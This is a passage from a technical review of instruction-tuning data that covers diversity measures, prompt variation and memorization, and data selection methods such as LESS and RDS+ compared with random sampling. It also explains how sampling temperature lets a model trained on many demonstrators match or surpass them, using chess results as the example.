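Here i and j are two different examples in the dataset, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The rank rᵢⱼ is 1 if j is the closest example to i, 2 if it is the second closest, and so on. Dividing by the rank gives close neighbours more weight, because an example adds little if the dataset already contains a similar one. The density σⱼ is 1 divided by the sum of the distances from j to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole pool, so it is high where examples are close together. The constants α and β control how much closeness and density matter, and the researchers set them to 1 and 0.5.

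Suppose, for example, that prompts lie along a line. Set A has prompts at 0, 0, 5 and 5, two pairs of duplicates, and set B has prompts at 0, 2, 4 and 6. The distances between the six possible pairs add up to 20 in each set, so the average distance is 3.3. Leaving density out for now, each prompt in A has one neighbour at distance 0 and two at distance 5, so it scores 0/1 + 5/2 + 5/3 = 4.17, and the whole set scores 16.7. In B, the outer prompts each score 2/1 + 4/2 + 6/3 = 6 and the inner ones 2/1 + 2/2 + 4/3 = 4.33, for a total of 20.7. NovelSum therefore ranks B higher, which is the right order because B covers four kinds of request and A only two.

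NovelSum weights distances by density because equal distances between embeddings don't always mean equal differences between prompts. Two coding problems may have very similar embeddings but need quite different programs. Coding and maths prompts tend to cluster, so NovelSum gives more weight to the distances among them. If the ten nearest neighbours of one prompt are four times as close as those of another, its σ is four times as large, and with β at 0.5 the distances to it count double.

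Removing the weights for closeness cut the correlation on Llama from 0.97 to 0.55, while removing density cut it only to 0.91. The measure is also sensitive to its settings, since raising β from 0.5 to 1 lowered the correlation to 0.76. If the researchers chose the settings using the same 53 datasets, 0.97 is too high an estimate, and the 0.90 on Qwen is a better one.

The mix of datasets also makes a high correlation easier to get. Some sets just repeated the same 100 examples, and others came from collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, which probably have worse answers as well as less variety. But NovelSum also ranked sets from a single pool fairly well. As a more direct test, Yang and colleagues built a dataset by repeatedly adding the example that would raise NovelSum the most. A Llama model trained on it scored 6.47 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.18 for a random selection and 6.33 for the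 best of the existing methods.

### Whole instructions, their parts and response tokens

All of this treats an example as a single point, but diversity can also vary at a finer level. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of Llama models, mostly Llama 2 7B, on sets drawn from 117,000 instructions. The instructions came from Alpaca, LIMA, Dolly (written by a company's employees) and ShareGPT (users' conversations with ChatGPT). Nemotron 70B wrote new answers to all of them, so answer quality and differences between demonstrators should have had little effect on the results.

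The researchers varied diversity at three levels. For whole texts, they sorted the examples into about 2,000 groups by meaning and drew from more or fewer groups. For parts of texts, they had a language model tag each part with labels such as "spelling check" and varied how many different tags the set contained. For tokens, they varied how many different moderately common tokens the set contained. They did this separately for instructions and responses, keeping the number of examples fixed. An LLM judge then compared each model with one trained on 10,000 random examples, where a score of 50 meant a draw.

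The table gives the estimated change in score from the least to the most diverse set, based on the slopes of the lines the researchers fitted.

| What they varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instructions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Parts of instructions | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in instructions | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Whole responses | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Parts of responses | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
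| Tokens in responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

Varying the tasks and topics in the instructions helped, but less as the dataset grew. Varying the tokens in the responses helped most. The researchers suggest this is because the loss is computed only on the response.

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the least diverse set at one level may be much more extreme than at another. Nemotron both wrote the training answers and judged the results, although GPT-4o and another judge gave similar trends. Response length could also explain the trend, since longer responses contain more distinct tokens and average length correlated with the score at 0.73. But the trend remained when the researchers held responses to about 500 tokens.

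The cause is still unclear. Counting words instead of tokens removed the clear benefit, even though a varied vocabulary should matter either way. The researchers suggest that diversity has to be measured in the units the model processes. But in the extended version of the paper (2025), they chose data for Llama 3 using Llama 2's tokens, which differ considerably from Llama 3's, and still saw an improvement.

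The benefit from response tokens is compatible with the poor results for word counts in NovelSum's comparison, because the type-token ratio measures repetition within each example, whereas *From Macro to Micro* counted distinct tokens across the whole dataset. In a set of recipes, for example, each answer can use varied words even if most of those words also appear in the other answers.

The two studies conflict more over embedding distance. *From Macro to Micro* found that the average distance between instructions had a correlation of only 0.11 with the score, while Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 for total distance in their Llama tests. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues' datasets differed more from one another, including in the quality of the answers.

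### Fixed prompts and memorization

Too little variety in prompts can also make a model look as if it has memorized its training data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the reported difference in generalization between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) to prompts that never changed during training. Chu and colleagues (2025) had argued that SFT memorizes while RL generalizes, and their claim had become widely accepted.

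The experiments used two games. In Sokoban, the model pushes a box around a grid, and the training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right. In General Points, the model combines four cards to make 24, and the training prompts always made a jack, queen or king worth 10. The test prompts changed these details, for example by using 1 for up and 2 for down, or by making the picture cards worth 5.

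After ordinary SFT, Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded in 98% of normal Sokoban games and in none with renamed moves. Lin and colleagues suspected that it was ignoring the new names, so they built a version in which the prompt asked for moves as numbers but the scoring software accepted only the old words. The model succeeded in 93% of these games, which means that it could still solve the puzzle but no longer followed the prompt's instructions for naming moves.

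They then varied the prompts, using random words for the four moves in each Sokoban example and several values for the picture cards in General Points. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model and game | Prompts in training | Normal game | Changed instructions | Fake version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sokoban | Fixed | 98 | 0, 0, 0 | 93 |
| Qwen, Sokoban | Varied | 91 | 92, 89, 84 | 0 |
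| Llama, Sokoban | Fixed | 92 | 0, 0, 0 | 90 |
| Llama, Sokoban | Varied | 91 | 89, 91, 85 | 0 |
| Qwen, General Points | Fixed | 61 | 23, 25 | 1 |
| Qwen, General Points | Varied | 78 | 71, 70 | 0 |
| Llama, General Points | Fixed | 71 | 0, 0 | 68 |
| Llama, General Points | Varied | 82 | 64, 72 | 0 |

Varied prompts almost eliminated the problem in Sokoban and greatly reduced it in General Points. As with the string-replacement rules, a model does not need to use an instruction that never changes.

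But varied prompts alone didn't help with harder puzzles. On a larger Sokoban grid with two boxes, Qwen's success rate fell from 19% with fixed prompts to 9% with varied ones. Demonstrations with written-out reasoning raised it to 28%, and combining reasoning with varied prompts raised it to 40%. The model trained with RL reached 10%.

This doesn't show that SFT can replace RL, because the reasoning came from another model already trained with RL on the same game. The RL comparison was also weak in places, as the Llama version won only 43% of normal Sokoban games, and Lin and colleagues tested only two games and two base models. But other researchers have since reached similar conclusions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons often used short training runs or left out long reasoning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang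 and colleagues (2026) found that SFT generalized as well as RL when both drew on the same total number of attempted solutions, and better when the SFT data also came from a careful mix of sources.

Training with a fixed prompt isn't always harmful. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one wording, and tested them with ten paraphrases. Before training, the score of Qwen3 1.7B ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the wording. After training with one of the two prompts tried, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. Overall, variation between paraphrases fell by 67% to 71% for this model and by 54% to 57% for the 4B version. The 8B version, which was already fairly consistent, showed no reliable change.

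The two results are compatible. Choi's paraphrases all ask for the same judgement, so a model can ignore the exact wording without performing worse. In the games, the right answer depends on the part of the prompt that changes. Developers therefore gain most from varying the details a model has to act on, such as names, formats and limits, and may gain little from rephrasing the same request.

### What diversity costs

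Selecting for diversity can bring in poor examples, because a garbled or irrelevant example is often unlike anything else in the dataset. Researchers usually have to remove such examples first. Yang and colleagues discarded examples under 256 tokens, because short ones were often low-quality and their embeddings could be outliers. *From Macro to Micro* ignored tokens that appeared fewer than ten times, many of which were names or typos. These precautions also exclude some valuable short examples and rare terms.

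Diversity works better combined with a measure of usefulness than on its own. When Han and Huang removed either of the two diversity steps from their selection method, the resulting models performed worse but still beat models trained on the full dataset.

When the amount of training is fixed, each added task also leaves fewer examples for the others. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 1 to 16 tasks with whole numbers, for the same number of steps. They then gave each model twenty examples of a new task, which was to find the number just before a given one. Models trained on 4 tasks got 0.3% right, those trained on 8 got 72%, and those trained on 16 got 21%.

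Most of the improvement from 4 to 8 tasks came from one closely related task, finding the next number. Models trained on the other tasks without it scored only 17%. The 16-task models had also practised that task, but half as much. Doubling their training raised their score to 36%, so less practice explains only part of the drop from 8 to 16 tasks. Each kind of model had only three runs and the scores varied a lot, but the results suggest that a few relevant tasks can help more than many unrelated ones.

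Giving every skill an equal share of the examples isn't necessarily the best compromise either. *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (2026) tested two base models with budgets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples, divided among five abilities. In all four cases, equal shares gave worse results than shares adjusted to each ability.

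## Choosing a subset from millions of examples

A developer with millions of demonstrations can't read them all and may not be able to afford to train on them all, so an algorithm has to choose a subset. It takes a data pool and a budget, which is the number of examples to keep. Some algorithms also take a query set, a few examples of the tasks the model should get better at. For school maths, the query set might be eight solved problems, and the algorithm would look for pool examples that help with those problems. A score such as instruction-following difficulty (IFD) doesn't use a query set, so it ranks the pool the same way whatever the model is for.

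### LESS: comparing gradients

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, estimate how much training on a pool example would lower the loss on a query. They do this with gradients. An example's gradient lists how fast its loss rises as each of the model's weights increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. After one small training step on a pool example z, the loss on a query q changes by about

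−η × [g(z) · g(q)]

Here η is the size of the step, g(z) and g(q) are the two gradients, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, η is 0.01 and the query's gradient is (3, 4). A pool example with gradient (4, 3) gives 12 + 12 = 24, so training on it should lower the query's loss by 0.24. One with gradient (−4, 3) gives −12 + 12 = 0, so training on it should leave the loss unchanged.

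LESS has four steps:

1. Train an adapter on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, saving a copy after each.
2. With each copy, compute a gradient for every example in the pool, adjust it for the way the training software scales its steps, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute gradients for the queries, average them within each type of task, and measure how well each pool example matches each average.
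4. Keep the examples with the best match to any one type of task.

The match is measured by cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients so that only their directions matter. In the example above, both gradients have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Without this division, the method heavily favours short answers, because a long answer's gradient averages over many tokens and tends to be smaller.

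Xia, Malladi and colleagues used LESS to select 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each of three benchmarks, which covered knowledge, reasoning and questions in nine languages. They trained three base models on the selected examples. LESS beat a random 5% in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. It beat the full pool in five of them, including all three with Mistral 7B but only one with Llama 2 7B.

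LESS can find useful examples that look nothing like the query. For a Bengali question about a passage, two simpler methods chose other Bengali texts, one of them about detecting hate speech. LESS chose an English question about a passage.

Its estimates are still approximate. They ignore how examples interact, so two identical examples get the same high score even though the second adds little. *GIST* (2026) also shows that a common shortcut in such methods, treating the model's weights as independent, fails for adapters.

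### RDS+: comparing hidden states

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, use a simpler measure that needs no gradients. As a model reads a text, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which reflects that token and everything before it. Their method, RDS+, averages the hidden states from the model's last layer over the whole example, prompt and response together. Token i in an example of L tokens gets the weight

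wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

With four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because their hidden states reflect more of the text. The score for a pool example and a query is the cosine similarity of their weighted averages.

The weighting helps a little. In a test with a pool of 200,000 examples, models trained on RDS+ selections averaged 46.4, compared with 45.8 for an unweighted average and 45.4 for the last token alone. Comparing only the responses gave 45.1, compared with 43.2 for only the prompts.

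### Letting queries take turns

LESS and RDS+ both produce a table with one score for each pair of query and pool example. The developer still needs a rule for using the table to choose a subset. Suppose there are two queries, a maths problem and a translation, and four examples in the pool.

| Pool example | Similarity to the maths query | Similarity to the translation query |
|---|---|---|
| A: algebra problem | 0.95 | 0.10 |
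| B: fractions problem | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| C: French translation | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| D: recipe | 0.20 | 0.30 |

If only two examples can be selected, choosing those with the highest scores gives A and B, which leaves the model with no translation examples to train on. Round-robin selection instead goes through the queries in turn and selects the closest remaining example for each. This gives A for the maths query and C for the translation query.

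With a budget of three, both rules select A, B and C, so the choice of rule matters less as the budget grows. In round-robin selection, a query can run out of good matches, and its later turns then add poor ones. Here, the translation query has only the recipe left on its next turn, and the same can happen in a large pool.

To build one dataset for several tasks, Ivison and colleagues score each example in the pool by its highest similarity to any of a task's queries, then select the top-scoring examples for each task in turn. When they instead averaged the scores across tasks, the trained model's average performance fell from 50.9 to 47.9. School maths problems generally had higher similarity scores than chat requests, so averaging would have filled the dataset with maths.

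### Random selection on large pools

A random sample takes almost no work to draw and keeps roughly the same mix of tasks as the pool, so any selection method should at least beat it. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six methods on two large pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million mostly machine-written examples, and the English portion of WildChat they used has about 440,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. They selected 10,000 examples with each method and compared the results with those from five random samples of the same size.

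Besides LESS and IFD, the methods were SelectIT, in which a model rates each example using several prompts; cross-entropy, which selects the examples with the highest loss; DiverseEvol, which repeatedly adds examples unlike those already chosen; and ZIP, which selects text that a compression program can't shrink much, a sign that it contains little repetition. The table gives averages over tests of reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

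| Training data | Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2 7B, WildChat | Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 57.0 to 59.3 | 58.5 to 59.6 | 51.6 to 54.0 | 52.8 to 54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 53.8 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 57.4 | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 58.7 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 60.4 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 52.1 |
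| ZIP | 58.8 | 60.5 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| Whole pool | 59.7 | 61.7 | 57.2 | 54.6 |

Of the 24 results, ten were worse than the worst random draw and only five beat the best one, each by less than a point. The random draws differed by up to 2.4 points. A paper that compares its method with a single random sample could therefore report a two-point gain that comes from luck.

Xia, Yu and colleagues also tried choosing the longest examples within groups of similar ones. This scored 56.2 and 55.5 on Llama, better than all six methods and every random draw, but it did no better than random selection on Qwen.

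Diddee and Ippolito (2024) found in *Chasing Random* that even the ranking of the methods is unreliable. They tested four methods (IFD, DEITA, ChatGPT's ratings and response length) on four datasets, selecting 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples. On Dolly, IFD gave the best AlpacaEval results at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so a developer who relied on a trial at the smaller size would have chosen the worst method for the larger one.

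The ranking of methods also changed with the test. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on an average of seven tests that included MMLU. At the largest budget, methods that did better on AlpacaEval tended to do slightly worse at following precise instructions.

Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples from only the examples that none of the methods had chosen. In most of their tests, models trained on these samples did worse than models trained on any method's selection. This suggests that the methods do favor useful examples, but an ordinary random sample contains enough of them to do about as well.

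### Selecting from 5.8 million examples

Ivison and colleagues got a much more favourable result for selection. Their pool of 5.8 million examples came from the source datasets of Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3, before its developers cut them down. For each of seven benchmarks, the researchers selected 10,000 examples and trained a separate Llama 2 7B model. They repeated this with a random 200,000 examples from the pool. In balanced random selection, they drew equal numbers from each source dataset where possible.

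| Selection method | Average, choosing from 200,000 | Average, choosing from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| GTR, a small embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not tested |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The larger pool helped RDS+ but hurt IFD. A larger pool is more likely to contain close matches for each query. For a method without queries, a larger pool mainly makes the selection more extreme, because 10,000 examples are the top 5% of the smaller pool and the top 0.2% of the larger one. The highest-scoring examples by IFD or perplexity may be odd rather than useful. IFD also tended to select conversations with ChatGPT. This helped on AlpacaEval, where IFD scored 44.6 and balanced random selection scored 29.0. On SQuAD, where the answers are short and taken from a passage,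 IFD scored 46.6, compared with 78.0 for balanced random selection.

Nearly two thirds of RDS+'s lead over balanced random selection comes from two of the seven tests, AlpacaEval and school maths. On maths, RDS+ doubled the score, from 16.5 to 33.9, using only eight queries. On MMLU, its lead was 2.2 points.

LESS and RDS+ are harder to rank. Xia, Malladi and colleagues found that an earlier version of hidden-state selection did no better than random selection, while Ivison and colleagues found RDS+ better than LESS. The earlier version used only the last token's hidden state and had no round-robin step. Changing the tokens used added about one point in Ivison and colleagues' tests, so the rest of the reversal must come from other differences, such as the selection rule or the choice of benchmarks. On the smaller pool, LESS still led by 5.2 points on questions in several languages, while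 RDS+ led by 12.2 on coding.

The researchers then used RDS+ to choose a single dataset of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. The official Tülu 2 mixture, which people had curated from the same sources, is the same size. The model trained on the RDS+ selection averaged 50.9, compared with 49.5 for Tülu 2 and 47.5 for balanced random selection.

RDS+'s win over the human curators depends on one test, school maths, where it scored 35.2 and Tülu 2 scored 22.7. Tülu 2 averaged slightly higher on the other six tests, 53.9 to 53.5, mostly because its model did better on AlpacaEval. It would be more accurate to say the algorithm matched the curators and found more useful maths data.

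### Knowing the target tasks

A query set gives the algorithm information that random selection doesn't use. In Ivison and colleagues' maths test, the eight queries were the same worked examples that precede each question in the prompt, so RDS+ could select data that matched the test's format as well as its subject. This is legitimate when a developer knows what the model will be used for, but it gives RDS+ an advantage in comparisons with general-purpose methods.

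It also explains much of the poor result for LESS in the test by Xia, Yu and colleagues. They wanted a general assistant, so they gave LESS 1,000 random examples from the pool as its queries. LESS was therefore selecting for similarity to the pool as a whole, which a random sample already provides.

Ivison and colleagues also tested RDS+ with queries that didn't come from the benchmarks. It still averaged 50.4 with queries from Arena-Hard, the set of difficult user requests, but 47.8 with queries from WildChat, barely better than balanced random selection. They concluded that a good general query set is enough, but their next experiment casts doubt on this. They selected 939,000 examples from the pool behind Tülu 3 and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. RDS+ averaged 76.1 with queries from the benchmarks and only 67.3 with queries from Arena-Hard, well below the 74.7 for balanced random selection.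 Arena-Hard queries gave the worst scores on several tests but the best AlpacaEval score, 84.5, so selecting with hard chat requests seems to produce a model that is good at answering them.

### How redundant the pool is

Selection helps more when the pool is lopsided. In the Tülu 2 pool, 71% of the examples came from OpenOrca, so a plain random sample would mostly contain one style of data. Balancing the sources raised the average score with 326,000 selected examples from 44.5 to 47.5, nearly half of RDS+'s improvement over plain random selection. For developers who can label examples by source, balancing is worth trying before anything more complicated.

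OpenHermes already combined 16 sources and was fairly clean, so it left less room for improvement, and methods that rank examples one at a time could easily make the mix worse. When Xia, Yu and colleagues applied four such methods within groups of similar examples, the average score for one of them, cross-entropy, rose by 4.9 points on Llama and 3.2 on Qwen. They took this as evidence that diversity matters more than quality. But all four methods still scored below the average of the random draws on both models, so grouping mostly reversed losses caused by the ranking.

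*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the pool more directly. The researchers ran the same experiments on about 200,000 examples from Tülu 2's data and the same number from Dolci Instruct, a newer set with more maths, coding and precise instructions. With the Tülu 2 data, gradients from LESS generally gave the best results. With Dolci Instruct, hidden states and text embeddings often did as well or better on reasoning, coding and school maths. LESS stayed ahead on questions in several languages, as it had in the two earlier studies.

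### Why the advantage shrinks as the budget grows

Nayak and colleagues also separated how to represent each example from how to select from the resulting scores, two choices that earlier papers had mixed together. They tested budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples on five tasks.

To test the representations, they sorted the pool into ten groups by distance from the queries and trained a model on 500 examples from each group. The loss on the queries rose steadily with distance only when they measured distance with LESS gradients. However, the lowest loss didn't always give the best answers. The group closest by text embedding had a much higher loss than the group closest by gradient, but gave better test results on four of the five tasks. LESS is good at finding data that lowers the loss, which is all its formula is designed to do.

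Round-robin selection worked best at small budgets. Rules based on optimal transport, which match the subset to all the queries at once, tended to do better at larger budgets. The original LESS rule, which keeps the highest-scoring examples, did worst on three of the five tasks, probably because it chose examples close to only a few of the queries, as in the toy table.

Whichever rule they used, the advantage over random selection generally shrank as the budget grew. Nayak and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. Leaving out some constants, it limits how much higher the loss can be after training on a random sample of B examples than after training on the subset closest to the queries:

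difference in loss ≤ C × [B^(−1/d) + B^(−1/2) + distance from pool to queries + distance from subset to queries]

C is a constant, and d is the number of values that represent each example. The first two terms fall as B grows, because a larger random sample resembles the pool more closely. The third term doesn't depend on the budget, so if the pool is very different from the target task, random selection can stay worse however many examples the developer takes.

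The theorem fits the general pattern but explains little of its size. LESS uses 8,192 values, and with d that high, raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers the first term by only 0.04%. The gap in the experiments closed much faster. The researchers suggest that the data may vary in far fewer than 8,192 ways, which would make the term fall faster. The proof also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of language models.

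A simpler explanation is that the best matches run out. The first few hundred examples can all be close to a query, but the ten-thousandth may be only loosely related to it. In some of the experiments, loss on the queries even rose as the researchers added more selected data.

The advantage can last much longer with a larger pool, because the good matches take longer to run out. When Ivison and colleagues selected from 5.8 million examples, RDS+ beat balanced random selection at every subset size they tested, up to 2.5 million.

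Instruction tuning can also make a model worse, however much selected data is used. Nayak and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B did better on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, before instruction tuning than after. Comparisons between selection methods often leave out the base model, so they can't detect such a drop.

### What selection costs

Scoring a large pool can take more computing than training on all of it. For each of their datasets, Diddee and Ippolito estimated the cost of renting the hardware or paying for ChatGPT's ratings.

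| Dataset | ChatGPT's ratings | DEITA | IFD | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 15,000 examples | $4 | $10 | $32 | $5 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 | $13 | $34 | $111 | $16 |
| FLAN, 88,000 | $21 | $57 | $188 | $29 |
| Evol, about 200,000 | $50 | $130 | $427 | $216 |

IFD cost more than training on the whole dataset in every case, and DEITA cost more in three of four. The dollar amounts are small, but a developer who only wants to save compute would do better with a random sample.

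Ivison and colleagues instead counted the calculations each method needs. By their formulas, scoring an example with RDS+ takes a third as much computing as training on it for two passes, and scoring it with LESS takes one and a half times as much. They didn't test LESS on all 5.8 million examples because that would have taken more computing than training on them all.

With RDS+, choosing 10,000 examples from the full pool takes about 190 times as much computing as training on them. At 326,000 examples, the ratio falls to about six. Selection and training together then take as much computing as training on roughly 2.3 million random examples, or 39% of the computing needed to train on the whole pool, and the model did as well as one trained on the whole pool (50.9 to 50.8). Ivison and colleagues found that at about this size, RDS+ starts to give better results than random selection for the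 same total computing.

Small budgets therefore tend to give the largest gain per example but the smallest gain per unit of computing. The gain per unit of computing rises if the developer reuses the scores. LESS took 48 hours on one graphics processor to compute gradients for 270,000 examples, but selecting data for a new task then took less than a minute.

A smaller model can also do the scoring. Ivison and colleagues had eight models select data from a smaller pool and trained eight models on each selection. Models trained on the selections of the smallest, which has 1.5 billion weights, averaged 61.9, compared with 62.4 for Llama 2 70B's selections. Nayak and colleagues used gradients from models with only 135 million weights to choose data for Llama 2 7B, and these choices matched or beat random selection on all five tasks. But Pythia 160M, a model of similar size, often did no better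 than random selection, so a developer should test a small scorer before relying on it.

### TuluTalk: combining two large datasets

Developers can also use labels to decide what to keep from datasets that others have curated. Djuhera and colleagues, who had labelled the Tülu 3 demonstrations by quality and type of task, labelled SmolTalk, another open dataset with about a million examples, in the same way. They then used the labels to choose examples from both datasets for a new mixture, TuluTalk. It has roughly 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3's set. Models trained on TuluTalk matched or beat models trained on either source on the main benchmarks.

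TuluTalk is still very large, so it is better evidence for careful trimming than for training on a few thousand examples. Matching Tülu 3 may also be fairly easy. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, a balanced random sample from the pool behind Tülu 3 averaged 74.7, while the official set of the same size averaged 73.3. The official set was at a disadvantage because its developers also wanted the model to be safe, which none of the seven tests measured.

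## What a model learns from many demonstrators at once

Even a carefully selected set of examples usually mixes the work of many demonstrators, who would often have answered the same prompt differently. A model trained on such a set performs about as well as its average demonstrator if it samples answers directly from the probabilities it learned. With a different sampling setting, it can outperform every demonstrator, or repeat their mistakes more often than they made them.

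### The mixture distribution

Suppose several demonstrators wrote the training data. For a prompt x, let g(i|x) be the chance that demonstrator i was the one who answered it, and fᵢ(y|x) the chance that this demonstrator would write the response y. Across the pooled data, response y then follows prompt x with probability

f(y|x) = Σᵢ g(i|x) fᵢ(y|x)

This is the mixture distribution. If the model gives each response the probability p(y|x), its average loss on the prompt is

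−Σ f(y|x) log p(y|x) = H(f) + KL(f, p)

where the sum covers all possible responses. H(f) measures how much the demonstrators' responses vary, and nothing the model does can change it. KL(f, p) measures the gap between the two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture exactly.

The model learns the spread of the demonstrators' answers, not a compromise between them. Suppose a prompt asks when a weekly meeting should start, and half the demonstrators answer "nine" and half "eleven". The model learns to give each answer half the time and never to answer "ten".

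The weights g(i|x) depend on how much each demonstrator wrote, so OpenAssistant's few power users have far more weight than its occasional contributors. The weights also depend on the prompt, because a lawyer, for example, will probably answer more of the legal questions. A model can learn to tell demonstrators apart by features like the prompt's topic.

The weight on each demonstrator also changes as the response unfolds. Suppose two demonstrators are equally likely to have answered, and one opens with "Great question!" half the time and the other 1% of the time. After that opening, the first demonstrator's weight is 0.5 / 0.51, or 98%, so the model will mostly continue in that demonstrator's style. This is why a model trained on a mixture of demonstrators can still write coherent answers.

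All this holds exactly only with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any distribution. Most prompts in a real training set come with only one answer, so the model has to infer the distribution of answers from those given to similar prompts.

### How temperature turns the mixture into a vote

Temperature changes how the software samples from what the model has learned, with no further training. At temperature τ, the probability of answer y becomes

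p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.6 in the mixture and four wrong answers have 0.1 each. Their squares are 0.36 and 0.01 each, which add up to 0.40, so the right answer rises to 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9. But if the right answer has probability 0.4 and one shared misconception has 0.6, the squares are 0.16 and 0.36, and the right answer drops to 0.16 / 0.52, or about 0.31.

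| Demonstrators' answers | Accuracy at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.25 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 right, four wrong answers at 0.1 each | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.997 | 1 |
| 0.4 right, six wrong answers at 0.1 each | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.4 right, one wrong answer at 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |

Near temperature zero, a model trained on many demonstrators' answers always gives the most common one, as if the demonstrators had voted. The right answer needs more votes than any single wrong answer, but not a majority. Demonstrators who are right 40% of the time can therefore produce a model that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, depending on whether they make the same errors.

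### When a model can beat its best demonstrator

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that a model transcends its demonstrators if its average reward over a set of test prompts is higher than that of the best demonstrator. The average reward could be, for example, the share of questions answered correctly.

They proved that this can't happen at temperature 1 if all the demonstrators are equally likely to answer each prompt. The model then reproduces the mixture, and its reward is the average of theirs:

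R(model) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

where k is the number of demonstrators. If three of them score 50, 60 and 70, the model scores 60.

At low temperature, a model can outperform its best demonstrator, which Zhang and colleagues call transcendence. They proved that some temperature below 1 achieves this exactly when always giving the most common answer would beat the best demonstrator. A single demonstrator is enough if that person usually knows the right answer and makes random mistakes, because the same mistake rarely recurs.

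A model can also outperform its demonstrators when they are specialists. Suppose ten specialists answer questions with four options, and each knows a different one of ten fields perfectly and guesses in the other nine. Each is right 10% + 90% / 4 = 32.5% of the time. On each question, one specialist knows the answer and nine guess, so the mixture assigns a probability of 0.325 to the right option and 0.225 to each wrong one. A model that learns this mixture scores 32.5% at temperature 1, the same as each specialist, but 100% at a temperature near zero. In practice, it would need a lot of data to learn such a small margin reliably.

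To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million weights on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the text of the moves, without pictures of the board, rules or ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

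Near temperature zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. In a blog post also called *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare this to a novice who plays whichever move a hall of weak players shouts loudest, since most of the players blunder sometimes but they rarely all blunder at once. Zhang and Malach took the idea from Maia 1, an earlier chess model trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 that also plays at about 1500.

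Lowering the temperature helped most in a few critical positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, it raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by 2.2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also played the move Stockfish rated best 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its data was less diverse. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way, perhaps because the remaining errors come from gaps in understanding that many players share. In common positions, moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating caps, but there were only three datasets, and most positions after the opening occur too rarely to measure.

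Model size is a less likely explanation. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained several of these chess models further on grandmasters' games. They got much better play by starting from a model of the same size whose original data had no rating cap. They also argue that pooling players' games blurs individual styles and suppresses rare but effective moves. A vote would suppress those moves even more, since it favours whatever most players do.

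### Denoising, selection and generalization

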